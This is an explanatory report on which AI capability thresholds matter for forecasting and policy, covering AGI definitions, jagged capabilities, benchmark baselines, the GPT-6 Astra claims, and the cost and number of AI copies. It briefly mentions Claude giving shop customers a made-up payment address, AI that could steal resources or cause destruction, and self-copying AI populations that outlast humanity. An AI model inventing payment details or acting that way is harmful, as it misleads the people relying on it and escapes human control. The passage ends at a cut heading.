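# Which AI capability thresholds matter for forecasting and policy: human level, the end of useful human input, and graded scales of generality

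## What a capability threshold is and what it is for

A capability threshold is a level of artificial intelligence (AI) ability that someone picks in advance to watch for. The best-known candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at least as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ a good deal. Forecasters estimate when AI will reach such thresholds, and governments and AI companies write rules that take effect when it does. Both groups have to decide what to watch for, and the decision affects what they recommend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes war games from 2024 in which the players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

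At any given time, a system has either crossed a threshold or not, whereas a graded scale places it at one of several ordered levels or gives it a continuous score. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) modelled their "levels of AGI" on the car industry's levels of driving automation. They argued that the driving levels had made it easier to discuss policy and progress clearly, and that for AI, defining the steps along the way was more important than defining an endpoint.

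A scale becomes a threshold when someone picks a level and attaches a consequence to it. A threshold may mark an abrupt change in the world, like the boiling point of water, but it doesn't have to. People don't change overnight when they turn eighteen, but the law has to draw a line somewhere. Much of the argument about AI is over whether AGI is more like the boiling point or the eighteenth birthday. Here, a "marker" means any threshold or level, of either kind, that a forecast or rule depends on.

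Markers serve two purposes. A forecast target is an event whose date a forecaster tries to estimate, while a policy trigger is an event that prompts action, such as adding safeguards or holding back a product. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that these purposes call for different qualities. A good forecast target connects to measurable trends, whether or not it would make a good public standard. A trigger for protective measures should go off early, and some false alarms are acceptable. A contract or statute that depends on whether AGI has arrived instead needs a verdict that independent judges would share, and a false alarm there does real damage.

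Sarma and colleagues give examples of mild triggers. Planners who had assumed a long wait for AGI should revise that assumption if AI systems could independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues distrust triggers that would change policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers designed to last for years, and no single milestone of that kind led to a dramatic policy change.

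### Performance, generality and autonomy

Everyday talk of "smart" AI runs together three properties that Morris and colleagues keep apart.

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people who have the skill. For example, Morris and colleagues rate spelling and grammar checkers at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults. They would judge English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English, because any checker would do well compared with someone who can't read it. A system can also perform better on a test than in use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but only competent as most people used it, because most people found it hard to write instructions that produced its best work.

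Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level of performance. A chatbot that drafts letters, translates, explains a tax form and writes a little code is far more general than a spelling checker. The level has to be stated because raising it shrinks the range. Morris and colleagues estimated that in September 2023 the leading chatbots could do a wide range of tasks at a low level. They matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple programming but fell below that level on most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

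Some writers define generality separately from performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes it as an agent's ability to operate across different contexts and tasks. Whether a definition includes performance affects which systems count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots already were AGI because they could do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues replied that a system that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct has breadth but not enough performance.

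Autonomy is how far a system carries out a task without a person directing it. A phone app that translates a street sign has almost none, because the user points the camera and decides what to do with the translation. An AI personal assistant that runs someone's errands unprompted has a lot. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. Morris and colleagues observe that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, someone learning to drive will want the automation switched off.

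Many definitions of AGI don't mention autonomy, which Aguilera Briones counts as a defect. A judge can apply a definition that requires a system to set its own goals, or one that requires it only to answer prompts. If a definition leaves autonomy out, the judge can't tell whether to count an ability that appears only under a person's direction.

### Jaggedness

AI improves unevenly across tasks, which researchers call jaggedness. Among tasks that people find about equally hard, a leading AI model will do some easily, do others only some of the time, and fail the rest. Human intuition about difficulty is a poor guide to which tasks it will fail or do well. The choice of threshold therefore matters much more than it would if AI improved at everything together, when one good test could stand in for all the others.

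Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives examples of uneven AI capabilities. The best models of 2024 answered about half the questions on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level problems that a web search won't solve, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for staff, Claude chose stock, set prices and chatted with customers. But it also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and gave customers a payment address it had made up.

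Those models are old now, and some of their failures have probably been fixed, but newer models have gaps too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet AI models could not reliably tell the time. On a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to the United Nations University's summary of the report.

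In practice, users can't see where a model's weak spots are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and argues that a model with an excellent average can still be hard to use if nobody knows which one the next task will fall into. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same.

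Will it last? Plenty of people in the field expect jaggedness to fade. Some of them picture a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can do whatever a human employee can do from home. Others expect AI to take over AI research and then repair its own remaining weaknesses. Toner thinks they may be right but sees several reasons for doubt:

- Training by trial and reward works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody has a comparable check for business strategy or for planning an event.
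- A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model. The knowledge of a university finance officer is spread over awkward web portals, out-of-date guidance and the question of which colleague to ring.
- A scientist's AI assistant works among friends, whereas a military system, or anything open to the public internet, has people actively trying to trick it.
- Physical work lags behind desk work, and much apparent desk work leans on physical experience. An old hand who advises a laboratory by video call is drawing on decades of tinkering.

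AI could still overtake people at nearly everything eventually, as Toner says. The claim is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. That order can matter for safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning skills.

The idea of AGI still makes sense when capabilities are jagged, at least if AGI means matching human experts at every task, since a system either does that or doesn't. But jaggedness makes it hard to tell how close a system is to AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

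### Three stages, and how two forecasts can both be right

Even with an agreed definition, forecasters may be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

1. A capability exists. Some system has the ability for the first time, probably inside the company that built it and possibly without outsiders knowing.
2. The capability is in operational use. Companies have built it into products and ways of working that many people rely on, though the broad effects have yet to appear.
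3. Society begins to change. Productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states start to move by an amount that people can measure.

Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, when a system becomes able to do the work, and economists forecast the last, when the effect appears in wage and employment figures. So a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

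That reconciliation depends on a gap of fifteen years between the two events. This is reasonable, even short, by the standard of electricity in American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But AI could spread faster, because software reaches its users over the internet, while factories had to be rewired. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a capable enough system might help to install itself. Someone who expects the drop-in remote worker in 2030 would still disagree with the economist even if they agreed on definitions.

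The stages suit different decisions. Safety rules need a marker at the first stage, because an AI model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists. Labour policy can wait longer for evidence, although Sarma and colleagues say that retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so work on them has to start before the jobs go. Definitions of AGI sometimes mix up the stages. An AI system that is able to replace most workers has reached the first stage, but whether it actually replaces them also depends on law, cost and public tolerance. Morris and colleagues exclude deployment from their definition for that reason.

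### Four tests for a marker

A marker is more useful if something important changes there, people can tell when AI has reached it, it leaves time to act, and interested parties can't redefine it.

One question to ask about a threshold is whether something important changes when it is crossed. The first time a computer beat the world chess champion in a match was easy to recognise, but it changed little outside chess. For AGI, the answer is disputed. Morris and colleagues thought that rapid social change might follow once a general system matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that shares two authors with the earlier one, suggests that there may be a series of large changes rather than one great step at human level. Important changes may also come before AGI, since a system could be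 dangerous in cyber attack or biology while falling well short of AGI on any definition.

"Better than a human" is untestable until somebody specifies which human, at what task, and under what conditions. Aguilera Briones calls for a test that a system could fail and whose outcome competent parties would agree on. It is easier to show that a system is not AGI than to show that it is. Testers can rule it out by finding things that people can typically do and it cannot, but to confirm it they have to keep looking until they stop finding any. Standard tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a 2020 exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43%, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The leading models then clustered in the high 80s, and the exam could barely separate them. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options 57% of the time, which raises the suspicion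 that the questions were in its training data.

*Does it leave time to act?* Mass unemployment would do very well on the first two tests but poorly on this one, because preparations should be in place before it happens. A marker that comes too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues mention research that nobody pursues and compliance burdens that favour big firms over start-ups. How much warning is enough depends on the pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively and with wide uncertainty, that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power behind AI about tenfold a year. At that rate, a marker reached with a tenth of the effective computing power at which a danger appears gives about a year's warning.

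One consideration in choosing a threshold is whether an interested party can redefine it. For some years, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a clause under which some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed, in a statement included in software developer Simon Willison's history of the clause. They removed the clause in April, according to iClarified's *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity* (2026).

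A public rule needs more protection than a contract between two firms, which they may amend as they please. Aguilera Briones proposes an audit of who wrote the definition and who may revise it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, and who can check or overturn it. A stake in the outcome doesn't make a definition wrong, and revision can be honest. The warning sign is a change applied retroactively to results already known. The audit's questions are useful, although Aguilera Briones applied the framework alone and no one has tested whether different assessors would reach the same judgements with it.

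### Three positions on what to watch for

One view is that the most important threshold is human level, when AI matches a specified group of people on a specified set of tasks. A second is that the decisive threshold comes later, when human contributions stop being useful and removing people from a field would raise its output. A third is that no single threshold is decisive, and that forecasters and policymakers should place AI systems on a graded scale of how strong and how broad their abilities are.

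## What counts as human-level performance

"Human level" can refer to several different thresholds, and few people who use the phrase say exactly which one they mean. The threshold depends on which people AI must match, at which tasks, and at what cost, and on whether it must learn a job the way a new employee does.

### Which people

Human-level performance could mean matching a typical person, a skilled person or the best person in the world. A typical adult does everyday tasks, such as summarising a news story, nearly as well as a skilled one. The gap is very large on specialised tasks, such as translating Finnish into Korean, which is why Morris and colleagues compare AI only with adults who have the relevant skill.

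At the other extreme, an AI system that matched the best experts at everything would have no human counterpart. People specialise, and a physicist with a doctorate may know other branches of physics only about as well as an undergraduate does. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that no individual meets the strong definitions of AGI that are now common, and that only a large group of top experts pooling their abilities would. It uses "human-competitive" for systems that do a broad range of tasks as well as a typical professional, and "expert-competitive" for those that do them as well as a human expert.

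Comparing AI with a typical person requires a definition of "typical." ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how one test sets its human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Before launching it, ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes everyone who got stuck, so on hard levels the baseline is probably a higher standard than the median member of the public could meet.

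### Which tasks

A definition of human-level performance can require AI to do every task or only most of them. Requiring every task is a clear standard, but a single exception could keep AI from meeting it for years. Requiring most tasks is less clear because it depends on what one counts. AI might do most kinds of task without doing the work that accounts for most working hours or most wages.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Looking after an elderly man counts if an agency charges for it, but perhaps not if his daughter does it. The list of valuable work may also shift as AI improves. When machines make a service very cheap,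 its share of the economy can shrink while the share of work that people still do better grows.

Many definitions cover only cognitive tasks, roughly those that someone could do from a computer at home. AI could meet one of these definitions before any robot could unblock a sink. Meeting a definition that covers all tasks would also require capable robots, which may take much longer. Some tasks are hard to classify as cognitive or physical. Driving takes little strength, and the hard part is seeing what is going on and predicting what other people will do, but a mistake can still cause a crash.

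### Cost and learning

If a definition sets no limit on cost, an AI can qualify as human-level even at a price no employer would pay. Including cost makes the threshold more relevant to jobs but harder to test, because the result changes with wages and computing prices. The result also depends on how human cost is measured. ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also priced the energy a brain uses over the same period as if it were electricity, and got 0.067 cents per game, about 19,000 times less.

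Some definitions of human-level AI also require the ability to learn, much as employers expect new recruits to improve during their first month. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that human-level AI should be able to learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this standard, a machine that had a thousand skills but couldn't learn another would fall short.

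Some researchers would also consider how much training data a system needed. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet. Bach would expect it to have read far less than a person and to reason much better.

### Four definitions, two of them called HLMI

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, a research project that has since run larger surveys, also asks about HLMI but defines it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

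Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sets another high standard with "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thinks this is probably harder to reach than the full automation of AI research, because the system would have to eliminate all its weaknesses relative to people, including in areas such as vision. For example, a system could write excellent AI research code and still read diagrams poorly.

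| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", not specified | Most economically valuable work | Not mentioned |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | A typical human | Most human professions | Not mentioned |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people |
| Greenblatt's top-human-expert-dominating AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Need not be cheaper than people |

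None of the four mentions learning on the job, though it's hard to see how a system could practice most professions without it.

People often confuse the two HLMIs because they share a name and an abbreviation, but their definitions differ greatly. Suppose AI could do the work of a typical accountant, lawyer, teacher and most other professionals, but was very bad at plumbing. It would count as HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition but not under AI Impacts'. Anyone who puts the two sets of survey results on one chart is therefore comparing forecasts of different events. Sarma and colleagues, who define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, are careful to describe it as related but not identical to the HLMI of the AI Impacts surveys.

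Müller and Bostrom's phrase "as well as a typical human" is also ambiguous. A typical human can't perform surgery, so read literally, the phrase would set no standard for surgery. They presumably meant a typical member of the profession.

### An example with ten kinds of task

Suppose testers have compared an AI system with skilled adults on ten kinds of task. Its percentiles are 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 80, 70, 55, 40 and 20, where 80 means it does better than 80% of skilled adults.

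The system's mean percentile is 74, so it meets a standard that requires human-level performance on average. It also meets a "most tasks" standard, because it reaches the median on eight of the ten tasks. It fails an "every task" standard because it is below the median on the other two. It also fails a standard that requires the 90th percentile on most tasks, because it reaches that level on only five.

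Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, have proposed a "most tasks" rule. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes their list of ten very different tasks. A system should complete at least eight of them, in any combination, to provide strong evidence of generality.

Several of the verdicts on the invented system can change without any change in the system:

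- Suppose its two weak tasks are fitting kitchens and nursing patients. If only cognitive tasks count, it now reaches the median on every one.
- If those two tasks account for 60% of all wages, it doesn't outperform people at most economically valuable work.
- Testers could compare it with all adults instead of skilled ones. Someone who is better than only 20% of professional translators is still better than nearly everybody else at translation, so the system might pass on every task.

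In an average, the two 99s make up for the 20, but they wouldn't for an employer who needed all ten tasks done. A percentile is also only a rank. Going from the 50th to the 60th might take a slight improvement and going from the 89th to the 99th a huge one, yet each adds the same amount to the mean.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that chatbots were AGI. Agüera y Arcas later told Musser that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, calls human level "an arbitrary point". If AGI requires only generality, it arrived years ago, but most people now mean something else by the term.

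Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI takeover risk, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She said the model couldn't yet do some useful cognitive work that people did, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought better prompts wouldn't fix this, because AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. In her view, this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at one-off tasks.

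The vending machine is a good counterexample under a definition that covers virtually all cognitive tasks. It is a much weaker one under OpenAI's definition, "most economically valuable work", which allows for many failures. Under that definition, Ball is wrong only if the work Opus 4.5 couldn't do better than people made up at least half of the total. Neither side estimated that share in the published exchange.

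Cotra doesn't find the argument over the word AGI very interesting. She proposes another milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, in which AI systems and the chips, power stations and robots that support them could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. She thinks this might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that view crazy. If so, the word AGI obscures a large disagreement about the future.

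In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman offered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, an unusual definition of AGI as AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang said AGI in this sense had been achieved, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. The test is usefully concrete, but a firm can reach that value on one good idea and a burst of investor enthusiasm, so passing it is weak evidence that an AI can do a wide range of tasks.

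#### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The argument intensified on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Huang then wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither named a definition or test when making the claim.

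Brockman did emphasize ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depended heavily on the test set-up. Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and requires a model to choose which notes to carry forward through a game. It scored 99.9% in a second set-up, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. There it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quoted at the launch, described this as effectively human parity on the benchmark.

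There is a case for counting either score. People remember their train of thought between moves, so a set-up that discards a model's reasoning between moves could be an unfair handicap. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which also allow a like-for-like comparison between companies. Astra still falls some way short of that requirement.

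ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and it had warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Even a score of 99.9% shows only that Astra can learn this kind of puzzle about as efficiently as a person, not whether it can learn to run a hospital ward or sell insurance.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right. Such failures would disqualify Astra under any definition that requires AI to match people at everything, but a few of them would not disqualify it under a "most tasks" rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed content to leave the definition unsettled. He called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term",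 while suggesting that it was more or less here.

The launch also raised the question of whether the abilities have to belong to one system. Within days, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to check it. The AGI Society points out that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do together. This distinction may hardly matter for the effect on jobs, since an employer can use several systems, but it does matter for a claim about one named model.

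Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a similar claim, that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence could support the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a broad profile of mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns. Economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Some of these conclusions might now be different, because Astra is a much stronger system and its ARC-AGI-3 results bear directly on learning. The evidence needed for the economic definitions is still missing.

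#### Later claims

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, doesn't think AGI has arrived. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in October he predicted it for 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year, he had listed continuous learning, memory and more reliable reasoning among the problems still to solve. Cotra named the first two as gaps as well. This part of the dispute is about facts rather than definitions, and researchers can test whether a model gets better at a job by doing it.

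In November, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence in the post. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice, and that robots couldn't match an eight-year-old.

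LeCun's examples show that AI has not reached human level at every task, including physical ones, but they don't bear on definitions that cover only work done at a computer. His comparison with a 17-year-old learner driver is also open to objections. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reader who answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Another noted that self-driving cars already carry paying customers. Many people with a licence also wouldn't attempt to drive in all conditions.

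On this evidence, no AI system yet meets the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, because machines can't do every physical task better and more cheaply than people. It is harder to say whether any system meets OpenAI's definition, because people would first have to agree on how to add up economically valuable work.

### Does "human" name a definite standard?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the more basic objection that "human" doesn't name a fixed comparison class. People differ in ability, education, culture and the tools they can use. There is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to combine the scores, and no fixed budget of time and computing power. So the claim that a system "performs at the level of a human" has no definite meaning. Majumdar adds that people aren't general in any formal sense either. They are adapted to a narrow range of circumstances and routinely fail at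 large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

In Majumdar's framework, a claim about AGI has a meaning only once someone has stated the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Write $\mu$ for the mix of tasks and $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ for the score of system $A$ on task $\tau$ with resources $B$. The system's general performance is then its average score over the mix:

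$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

A different mix of tasks gives the same system a different score. Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the highest score the system reaches on all but a fraction $\delta$ of tasks. For the invented system with ten equally common kinds of task, the average percentile is 74. On the stricter measure, it scores 90 if it may fall below that score on half of the tasks, 55 if it may do so on a fifth, and 20 if it may not do so on any. Requiring a score on "most tasks" or on "every task" therefore means applying the same rule with a different value of $\delta$.

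Majumdar further argues that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can't move the average by more than 0.01, so a system that exceeds the threshold by more than that will still pass. Slightly rewording every task could lower the average further, because a brittle system might do worse on all of them. Testers can check for this by rewording the tasks.

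The natural reply to the main objection is to state a reference sample. Children also vary a great deal, but a doctor can still say that a girl is tall for her age by using a chart based on measurements of many children. ARC Prize's reference sample was 500 members of the public. Its finding that Astra used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels is definite, whether or not those people represent humanity. Stating the sample also fits Majumdar's framework, which requires only that people state what they are comparing. Employers and labour ministries need the human-level comparison that Majumdar dismisses as "sociological", because they want to know whether AI can do the work as well as the people who would otherwise do it.

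The human sample has to be clearly defined, and the comparison with it has to be fair. ARC Prize also tested Astra with the ability to write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and planning tools for particular games. The human participants had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Many skilled adults now do their jobs with AI's help, so testers also have to decide whether to let human participants use it.

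Reference samples are also much easier to collect for some tasks than for others. ARC Prize's participants could try about nine games in a 90-minute session, but no study could realistically have 500 people each run a hospital for a year. Claims about human level are hardest to check for work of that kind.

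## Whether anything decisive happens at human level

The main argument for treating human level as decisive is about labour:

1. An AI that matches people at every task can replace any worker.
2. Software is cheap to copy, so one such AI can quickly become millions.
3. The supply of labour therefore jumps when AI reaches human level.

A jump in labour would matter a great deal because the number of workers limits how fast an economy can grow. A company can double its stock of AI chips in a year, which no country can do with its population. OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later, according to *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. If chips could do everything workers do, the workforce could grow as fast as the supply of chips.

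The argument depends on AI matching people at every task rather than most of them. Suppose a company's accounts take ten hours of work, and AI takes over nine of those hours at almost no cost. An accountant can then do ten times as many accounts, because each set needs only one human hour. If AI does 99% of the work, the figure is a hundred. In general, if AI does a share $f$ of the work for free, output per human hour rises by a factor of

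$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

When $f$ reaches 1, the number of people no longer limits output. If that is right, AGI marks a real change in what limits output rather than a cutoff set by convention.

There is also a practical case for watching human level. Most people have a rough idea of what the phrase means, and humans are the only known example of general intelligence. Nobody has a full list of the abilities needed to run a hospital or start a company, but people do both, so human abilities must be enough. A forecaster can therefore use "human level" to describe a very capable AI without knowing which abilities matter.

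Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of Wired, shares Majumdar's doubt that human intelligence is general at all (Taipei Times, 2025). But the practical case depends only on the weaker claim that human abilities are enough for human work.

### Can an AI that matches people replace them?

Being human is itself an advantage in some tasks, such as serving on a jury, and the AI Impacts surveys tell respondents to ignore these. AI Impacts (2014) adds that a few diners who insist on human waiters wouldn't make much difference, so it would be a mistake to treat the threshold as unmet because of them.

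Permission is a bigger obstacle. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly, use medical research as an example in their AI as Normal Technology essay *AGI is not a milestone*. Medical researchers sometimes have to run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think society shouldn't and won't let AI do that, so AI can't do the whole job, however able it is. They expect similar bottlenecks in virtually every job.

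An AI that could do a job but isn't allowed to would still satisfy the first premise. But it wouldn't add to the supply of labour, so the conclusion follows only if employers and governments let AI do the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call people "a moving target". As AI makes some tasks cheap, workers move to tasks that AI can't yet do. This is a good reason to doubt that mass unemployment will follow when AI can do *most* valuable work, as in OpenAI's definition of AGI. The argument fails if AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people, because the only tasks left for workers would be those where customers insist on a human or the law requires one.

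AI can also replace people without doing the work as well as they do. AI Impacts imagines a machine whose haircuts are slightly worse than a hairdresser's but so cheap that every hairdresser goes out of business. By a strict standard, this machine has not reached human level at cutting hair, so AI could completely change the labour market while remaining below that threshold.

### What the copies cost, and how many there could be

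Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips and electricity to run. Katja Grace pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that AI able to match people, however expensively, could come years before AI that does so for the cost of hiring a person.

According to AI Impacts, the threshold that matters for jobs and very fast economic growth is AI at the price of human labor. Price matters much less for danger, because an AI that might steal resources or cause destruction is a worry even if it costs $10 billion a year to run.

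Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, could do the same task for $1 to $10. This comparison applies to tasks well within the model's abilities. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, found that costs rise steeply near the limit of what a model can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. An older OpenAI model, o3, cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, more than a person would charge, and it failed half of them.

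Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion in a reply. It found that the ratio of a model's cost to a person's cost on the same task hadn't risen from one leading model to the next, even as the tasks got longer. When it counted only tasks that AI could do for 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that AI could manage still doubled about every three months.

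Both could be largely right about cost. Getting the last bit of performance out of any one model is expensive, but a later model may do the same work cheaply. Redwood Research points out that spending more on each task would make abilities arrive earlier than the existing trend implies. That suggests human-level AI might be expensive and scarce at first and become cheap some time later.

An AI that can do a worker's job but costs more than the worker might not stay more expensive for long. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a newer estimate, from September 2026, of a thirteenfold fall each year since 2023. At those rates, an AI that cost a hundred times a worker's wage would match the wage in two or three years. The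 wait could be longer, though, because Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the very best models had been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. In addition, some of the cheapest models are small ones trained to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that these do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem to fail more easily elsewhere.

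The number of AGI copies matters as much as the price of each one. *Counting AGIs* observes that if AGI were so expensive that only a few copies could run, the world would look almost the same the day after it arrived. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be like nearly doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 shows how uncertain such counts are. It started with the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion a day. It then converted tokens into workers in two ways:

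- People think at roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so a day's work takes it 0.8 to 8 million. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the two gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by a guess at the brain's, gives only about 100,000. Both estimates apply only to tasks the models could already do.

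Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's working population is at least about a hundred times larger than that. Epoch AI therefore concluded that, with the chips of 2025, even an AI that could fully replace people wouldn't have caused explosive growth. If so, the size of any jump depends heavily on how many chips exist when AI reaches the threshold, and there will soon be many more. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of an efficient open model.

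### A jump or a climb

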